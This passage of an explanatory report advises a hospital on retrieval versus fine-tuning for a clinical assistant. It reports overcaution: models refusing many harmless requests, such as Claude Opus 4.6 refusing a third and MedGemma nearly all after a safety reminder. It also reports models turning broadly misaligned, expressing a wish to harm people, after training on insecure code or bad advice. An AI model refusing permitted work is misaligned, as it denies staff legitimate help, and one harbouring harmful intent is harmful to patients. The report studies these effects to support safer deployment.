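Training on harmful answers can weaken refusals and also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions began to express a wish to harm people. This effect, called emergent misalignment, differs from an ordinary loss of refusals because harmless versions of the same training data don't produce comparable results (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026).

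Bad medical advice can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes an experiment on eight subjects, including health and law. For each subject, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, whatever the subject. The subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

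*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how common the effect is. After training on insecure code, only two of 12 open models became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion weights. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 did, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The medical result may partly reflect what the training taught directly, because the test includes questions about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the medical advice.

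When models were trained on code, stopping earlier could prevent misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. With medical advice, this was never possible because misalignment appeared too early. OpenAI's service didn't provide intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment from code training.

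Mixing in ordinary conversations may also help. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), each training set was half ordinary chat and half bad advice, and only one of six small models became significantly misaligned. Earlier training seems less likely to help. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI were just as susceptible as the others.

In these experiments, researchers made every training answer wrong, while a pharmacist might make a few mistakes in 500 examples. The experiments don't show how many errors would be needed to have the same effect, and the more likely harm from a few is a wrong dose. But the results are a strong reason for the hospital not to train on unreviewed advice, such as old help-desk replies.

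### Adding safety examples to the training

Mixing safety examples into the training data, the obvious remedy, made the problem worse when Paramkusham tried it. The share of harmful requests that the two safety-trained models didn't refuse rose by a further 9.6 points on average, and by 45 points for Gemma-2 2B with medical data. Results also varied widely between runs. Three Gemma-2 2B models trained on financial data, differing only in their random starting point, failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the requests.

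The likely reason is that the safety examples contained few refusals. They came from a public collection of replies that people had preferred, and most were simply helpful answers. Training Gemma-2 2B on these replies alone raised its rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. For the legal and financial data, this method also used over four times as many examples from the field as ordinary fine-tuning, which could have added to the harm. But the largest increase occurred with the medical data, where both methods used the same amount.

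Paramkusham also tried preference tuning, which changed almost nothing. The loss barely moved from its starting value, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether preference tuning can protect refusals when it works.

Training on examples that do teach refusal can make a model refuse too much. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights refused 32% to 36% of plainly harmless requests after training on safety examples alone. Adding an equal number of harmless requests with alarming wording cut this to between 14% and 17%. It also modestly increased the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded, from 2.1% to 5.1% in one comparison.

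### Restoring refusals afterwards

If a tuned model has lost refusals, the hospital can repair it instead of starting again. The simplest method trains another copy of the original model to be safer and adds the change in its weights to the tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ′ + α(θ_safe − θ)

Here θ′ is the tuned model's weights, θ_safe is the safer copy's weights, and α controls the strength of the repair. In the *SafeTune* experiments, fine-tuning on legal data lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate from 80.3% to 51.9%. The repair took seconds and raised the rate to 72.8%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a safeguard built into the training gave a rate of 93.6%.

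The higher figure exceeds the original model's rate, but it may not be better, because the average covers only harmful requests and doesn't measure whether the model also began refusing harmless ones. Several other safeguards barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, and one repair reduced a model's score on a mathematics test to zero. Each result comes from a single run.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, describe a more selective repair. They run harmful and harmless requests through the original model and average the vectors that it computes for each kind. The difference between the two averages, r, is a direction associated with refusing. They then alter the tuned model's weights so that a vector h inside it becomes

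h′ = h + α(r · Πh)r

Π keeps only the part of h that is typical of harmful requests. For a harmful request, r · Πh should be large, and the change pushes the model towards refusing. For a harmless request, it should be close to zero, which leaves the answer almost unchanged.

In a first test on a medical version of Llama-2-7B, a simpler form of the repair, without Π, cut the success rate of an automated attempt to get round the model's refusals from 31% to 4%. The tuned model already refused every openly harmful request in the test, so the repair could not improve on that. Chhabra and colleagues report a negligible change in needless refusals with the full method. A hospital should still check this on its own questions, because the model may refuse a nurse's question about a toxic dose if it resembles a harmful request.

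Both repairs need access to the weights, so customers of closed models can't use them. Anyone can use the prompt to remind a model to behave responsibly, but this seems to do little for an unsafe model. When Nakao and Takemoto tried it on the 17 models with the worst results, the models still broke medical ethics on an average of 84.6% of harmful instructions, down from 90.1%. The reminder also made the small MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

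### Tests on current models

Most of the evidence on both methods comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, or from larger models released in 2024. The main exceptions are the experiments on emergent misalignment, which included a model with 671 billion parameters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the vendors' terms of service.

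Nakao and Takemoto tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but without retrieval or further training. Newer models were generally safer. The median commercial model violated medical ethics on 23.7% of the harmful instructions, compared with 72.8% for the median open model. But Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions. A hospital that starts from such a model has more safety training to lose, and it will be tempted to train the model further because more of its refusals are needless.

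These results can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 refuse harmful requests less often when they answer from documents or after fine-tuning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results suggest that good safety training can largely survive retrieval. There is less reason for confidence about fine-tuning, because emergent misalignment was strongest in the largest models. A hospital can test its own assistant, but should first ask the vendor for permission to send harmful requests. One test of one fine-tuned model isn't enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating both the training and the testing, because the results can vary so much between runs.

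## Combining the two methods and keeping them current

The risk to refusals is a reason to train as little as possible. The hospital can leave the weights of the model that writes the answers unchanged and instead train the embedding model used for search, or add a small model that makes one decision, such as whether to ask a nurse what she meant. Both options work even if the main model's vendor doesn't sell fine-tuning.

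### Training a model to read search results

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model worse at using retrieved documents, because its training examples contain none. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) measured this with Llama-2-7B on a test that asks for the right code to call a model from the Hugging Face library. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, the model scored 61.1% without documents and 42.6% with them.

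Their remedy, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), puts passages into the training prompts. A typical prompt contains the question, the passage with the answer, and four distractors (passages that don't help). The training answer quotes the relevant sentence and reasons from it. With this training, Llama-2-7B scored 74.0% on the same test. But on two of the other four tests, RAFT was at most 0.3 points better than ordinary fine-tuning without documents.

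Some RAFT prompts contain only distractors but are still paired with the correct answer in training. Zhang, Patil and colleagues explain that this forces the model to memorise answers. This is a drawback for the hospital, because a model that had memorised "4 grams" could still give that dose when the search missed the new page.

*TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) compared training with and without prompts that contain only distractors. Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on computer science questions without retrieval and 63.6% with five retrieved passages. Training it only on prompts that contained the evidence lowered the score with passages to 61.8%, apparently because the model learned to rely on whatever the search returned. A RAFT-style mixture, in which 20% of the prompts contained only distractors, scored 67.3%. The paper's own method scored 68.2%, so even the best training only roughly matched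 the score without retrieval. In medicine, where passages helped from the start, the paper's method raised the score with retrieval from 61.7% to 64.8%.

The hospital could keep the distractor-only prompts but change the training answer to "the protocols I was given don't say". Neither study tested this, and the model might give fewer correct answers, as happened in Joren's experiment.

The training passages should come from the hospital's own search. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) points out that developers usually train a model on nearly perfect evidence and then deploy it with a noisy search, which makes it less accurate. The system in *Accurate RAG* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training on the right passage shuffled together with the search's other top results. With Llama-2-7B, it beat RAFT on four of five tests, including one with questions that need several facts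 (45.7% against 35.3%). The system also used a trained search model, so some of the gain may come from better search.

### Training the search model

To train an embedding model, the hospital needs questions paired with the passages that answer them. A language model can write the questions. *CustomIR* (2025) has one write several kinds for each passage, including keyword searches and open-ended questions. Training then minimises a loss of this form:

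L = −log( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) )

Here s is the similarity between the question q and a passage, d⁺ is the right passage, and the sum covers d⁺ and some wrong passages. The setting τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.05, the right passage is the adult dosing page, with a similarity of 0.80, and the only wrong passage is the children's dosing page, with a similarity of 0.85. The loss is 1.31. If training raises the adult page's similarity to 0.85 and lowers the children's page's to 0.75, the loss falls to 0.13.

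Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 150 questions about company financial reports. Training the search model raised accuracy from 38.7% to 42.0%, or five more right answers. Better conversion of the PDF files had a larger effect. With the untrained search model, accuracy was 26.7% or 34.7% with a standard conversion tool, depending on its settings, and 38.7% with their own tool. A hospital whose dosing tables get scrambled in conversion should fix the conversion before it trains any model.

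Poor training pairs can make the search worse. Varshney and Yadav trained their search model on the questions it had failed. In medicine, the share of questions for which it found the source passage fell from 48% to 34%, and the accuracy of the answers fell from 64.8% to 59.1%. They blame the questions, many of which weren't specific to one passage. "What is the recommended dose?" fits hundreds of pages, so training the model to match it to just one of them adds noise. Staff should remove such questions and test the trained search on real ones. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) describes a method that typically starts from an unlabelled collection and just five example pairs per task, which experts could choose carefully.

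### Training both

*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of training the search model and the answering model. The results are averages over four systems, each with a small embedding model and an answering model of 7 or 8 billion weights. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference on two public tests, and the training time on a machine with eight processors.

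| Parts trained | HotpotQA | Hours | PopQA | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 0 | 12.6% | 0 |
| Search model | 11.1% | 3.5 | 18.2% | 0.4 |
| Answering model | 28.4% | 23.8 | 32.1% | 2.9 |
| Both, separately | 29.3% | 27.4 | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| Both, jointly | 29.5% | 49.3 | 41.6% | 8.0 |
| Answering model, then search model | 30.0% | 61.0 | 41.0% | 9.4 |

The three ways of training both models gave similar accuracy, but training them separately was much faster. Separate training requires knowing which passage answers each training question, which is already known if the questions were written from passages. Much of the answering model's gain may come from changes in how it words its answers, because exact-match scoring counts a correct answer as wrong if it contains extra words.

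When Lawton and colleagues trained the search model separately, they changed only how it converts questions into vectors and left the stored passage vectors unchanged. A hospital that does the same can retrain its search model without re-indexing its documents.

### A small model that decides when to ask

If a nurse has been discussing paracetamol and ibuprofen and types "What's the daily maximum?", the assistant should ask which drug she means. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes a LoRA adapter, trained on a model with 3 billion weights, that decides whether to ask for clarification. It runs on the conversation before the search and again afterwards with the retrieved passages, because sometimes a question is clearly ambiguous only after the search returns several possible answers.

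The training set had 3,509 examples: 967 ambiguous questions, 1,800 plainly clear ones, and 742 that looked ambiguous but were settled by the conversation. The adapter decided correctly on 96.6% of 383 test questions, compared with 73.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.8% for the same small model without training. GPT-5.6 Sol caught slightly more of the ambiguous questions (93.3% against 91.3%), but it also asked for clarification on 27.5% of the plainly clear ones, compared with 0.5% for the adapter. Staff on a ward where nearly every question is clear would soon tire of an assistant that asked for clarification on a quarter of them.

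The comparison somewhat favours the adapter because the test questions came from the same process as the training examples. The untrained models also all received the same instructions, so a prompt written for GPT-5.6 Sol might narrow the gap. However, a similar adapter kept its lead on banking and telecoms questions, which the training hadn't covered.

### An order of decisions

The hospital should start with the system prompt alone and add a method only when the tests show a failure that the method can fix. In an email that Tessl quoted, OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI had a reason to say this because it was closing its fine-tuning service at the time, but the hospital can check the claim in an afternoon.

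1. Write a system prompt and run the tests.
2. If answers lack facts, paste the right page into the prompt by hand. If that fixes them, put short documents in every prompt and build a search for the rest.
3. If the search misses pages, repair the documents, the splitting and the keyword search. Train the search model only if it still misses them.
4. If the page is in the prompt and the answer is still wrong, improve the instructions or try a stronger model. Then consider training on the hospital's own search results, distractors included.
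5. If the facts are right but the behaviour is wrong, add examples to the prompt. Next, try a small separate model for the decision that goes wrong, and fine-tune the main model last.
6. Train a policy into the weights to shorten the prompt only if the saving repays the cost.

Varshney and Yadav offer a quick way to choose between steps 3 and 4. They ask the model each question four times without passages and four times with them, and check whether the passages contain the answer. In medicine, the model could already answer about 41% of their machine-written questions without passages, and the search missed the evidence for another 29%. In science and computer science, the model failed despite having the evidence on only 4% to 6% of questions, so training it to read better could have fixed at most about one question in twenty.

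Following this order, the hospital would use retrieval with a strict version filter for its dose limit. If the search fails on nurses' abbreviations, staff can add them to the indexed pages, and train the search model if that isn't enough. The system prompt is probably enough for the house style. If the model still leaves conditions out of its first sentence, the hospital can train it to imitate a copy that has the style guide in its prompt.

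The gifts rule is short enough to include in every prompt. If the assistant still overlooks it, the hospital could train a small adapter, like the one for clarification, to flag requests that involve a gift, and have the software add a reminder. The training set would need requests that only resemble gift letters, such as a note thanking a colleague for covering a shift. Nobody has tested this use, but it would keep the £50 limit in a document that staff can edit.

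For refusals, the permission filter protects patient records, and the system prompt can explain that emergency staff need to know toxic doses. If the assistant still refuses to answer the nurse, the hospital should try another vendor's model before training this one further, because that training could weaken the refusals the hospital wants to keep. Under this plan, the hospital might never fine-tune its main model.

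### When a shorter prompt repays the training

The number of questions needed to repay step 6 is

break-even = training cost / prompt cost saved per question

Suppose the policy is 50,000 tokens long, as some companies' policies are. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, so including the policy in each prompt costs 10 cents per question. Prompt caching, which discounts text already processed, lowers the price to $0.10 per million tokens, or half a cent per question.

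One training pass over 30,000 worked examples, the most that Liu, Wang and colleagues used, would cost about $750 if each example is 1,000 tokens long. This figure uses OpenAI's fine-tuning price for GPT-4.1, $25 per million tokens, because OpenAI lists none for GPT-6.2 Sol. If writing, checking and testing cost another $20,000 in staff time, the total is $20,750. The table applies this total to GPT-6.2 Sol and two Claude models, using prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*.

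| Model | Policy cost per question | With caching | Questions to break even | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.10 | $0.005 | 207,500 | 4.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $0.01 | 103,750 | 2.1 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.40 | $0.01 | 51,875 | 2.1 million |

At 2,000 questions a day, training would pay for itself compared with GPT-6.2 Sol in 104 days without caching and in 5.7 years with it. Including the charge for storing the text, 25 cents per 12 hours, shortens the 5.7 years only to about 5.4. Most of the cost to be recovered is staff time. Counting only the $750 training bill, the hospital would break even after 7,500 questions without caching and 150,000 with it.

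Two further costs favour the prompt. A tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. For a question with 1,000 other input tokens and a 300-token answer, the tuned model costs 0.16 cents more, which cancels about a third of what it saves compared with a cached prompt. The hospital would also have to pay for most of the work again whenever the policy changed.

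Caching can also make the whole policy cheaper to include than retrieved passages. Twenty passages of 400 tokens each, different for every question, cost 1.6 cents per question on GPT-6.2 Sol, about three times as much as the whole cached policy. For a one-page gifts policy of 500 tokens, training saves a tenth of a cent per question even without caching. At 2,000 questions a day, the training would take 28 years to pay for itself.

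### Correcting, withdrawing and deleting

With retrieval, staff correct a fact by replacing the page that contains it. With fine-tuning, they correct the training examples and train the model again. A system that combines the methods needs both corrections if its training examples contained the fact, because a tuned model may not follow a new rule in its prompt. Staff should also search for the old value in the system prompt, the notes attached to passages, stored answers and any worked examples, because an outdated "4 grams" in an example can contradict the new page.

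Withdrawing a document is harder to verify than replacing one, because the correct response is often for the assistant to say it doesn't know. After removing a page from the index, staff should ask the questions the assistant used to answer from it, since the model may still answer from its weights or from a related page. If the hospital trained the model on the document, removing it from the index doesn't remove what the model learned. If the hospital keeps a list of the training examples written from each document, it can find those examples and retrain without them.

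Personal data needs a more thorough search because people in the UK and the EU can ask an organisation to erase data about them in some circumstances. In a retrieval system, copies may be in the index, the archive, the vectors, the logs and the backups, but staff can find and delete them. A tuned model has no entry to delete, and even if it doesn't repeat a patient's name in a test, it may still be able to. The surest remedy is to retrain from the original weights without that patient's data. The same applies to a search model trained on questions that a language model wrote from patients' letters. Removing personal details before any training is much easier.

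### Tracing answers and limiting access

With retrieval, staff can trace an answer by rerunning the question with one logged passage removed or altered, which they can't do with a fact in the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues use a code to identify an internalised policy. Logging that code would show which version the model was supposed to follow, but not whether it did. The log should also record the versions of the main model, the policy, the search model, the index and any adapter, since a change to any of them can change an answer.

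Model weights have no equivalent of the permission filter. If the hospital trained its assistant on the pharmacy committee's confidential minutes, a porter who asked about them might get an answer. The hospital could train one adapter for committee members and another for everyone else, but each extra group would need its own training and tests. RAFT-style training brings the same risk into a retrieval system, because the model may memorise the passages it was trained on. So the hospital should train a shared model only on documents that every user may read. The clarification adapter lists options from the retrieved passages, so the permission filter has to run first.

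### When the vendor retires the model

An adapter works only with the base model weights it was trained on, so it is useless once that model is gone. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with every version that customers fine-tuned. OpenAI doesn't list the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, for fine-tuning, so customers will have to reproduce the tuned behaviour with a prompt or move to another supplier. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its notice for GPT-4.1 is dated 14 October, only three months before the shutdown.

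Microsoft will run its own customers' tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for longer, until a year after training ends. An institution that uses a model with published weights can run it for as long as it likes, though the model will fall behind newer ones.

Retrieval depends on vendors as well. Microsoft lists 15 April 2027 as the retirement date for three of its embedding models. Vectors from different models aren't comparable, so a hospital that uses one of the three will have to embed its whole corpus again and retune the search, though the documents can stay the same.

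The hospital should therefore treat its documents, training examples and test questions as the lasting part of the system and keep its own copies. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their only copies there had to move them.

### Which tests to run again

A change to one part of the system can cause failures in another. *TRIO* (2026) reports a test of Search-R1, a reasoning model that uses search, on questions that need several facts. The model answered 15.3% correctly when one of its five passages was replaced with an irrelevant one, and 1.4% when three were replaced. On a second test, going from one replaced passage to three lowered its score only from 19.2% to 16.0%. A hospital that changes its search therefore has to test the assistant's answers as well as the retrieved passages.

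| Change | Tests to run again |
|---|---|
| A page replaced | Questions about the page, including cases that apply the fact without naming it; a check for the old value |
| A page withdrawn | Questions that only this page answered, to see whether the assistant abstains |
| Splitting, search model or reranker | Retrieval of the marked sentences, correctness, abstention, permissions and the paired bias questions |
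| System prompt | House style, rules, abstention, refusals and over-refusals |
| A limit in a rule | Cases between the old limit and the new one |
| User permissions | The same questions from each type of account |
| Clarification adapter | Ambiguous questions, and clear ones that look ambiguous |
| New training of the main model | The full test set, general skills and refusals, over several training runs |
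| New base model | The full test set with a rewritten prompt, and the judge's agreement with experts |

OpenAI advises running representative requests through both the old and new base models and comparing their answers, speed and cost before switching. The hospital should start this comparison well before the shutdown date, while the old model is still available.
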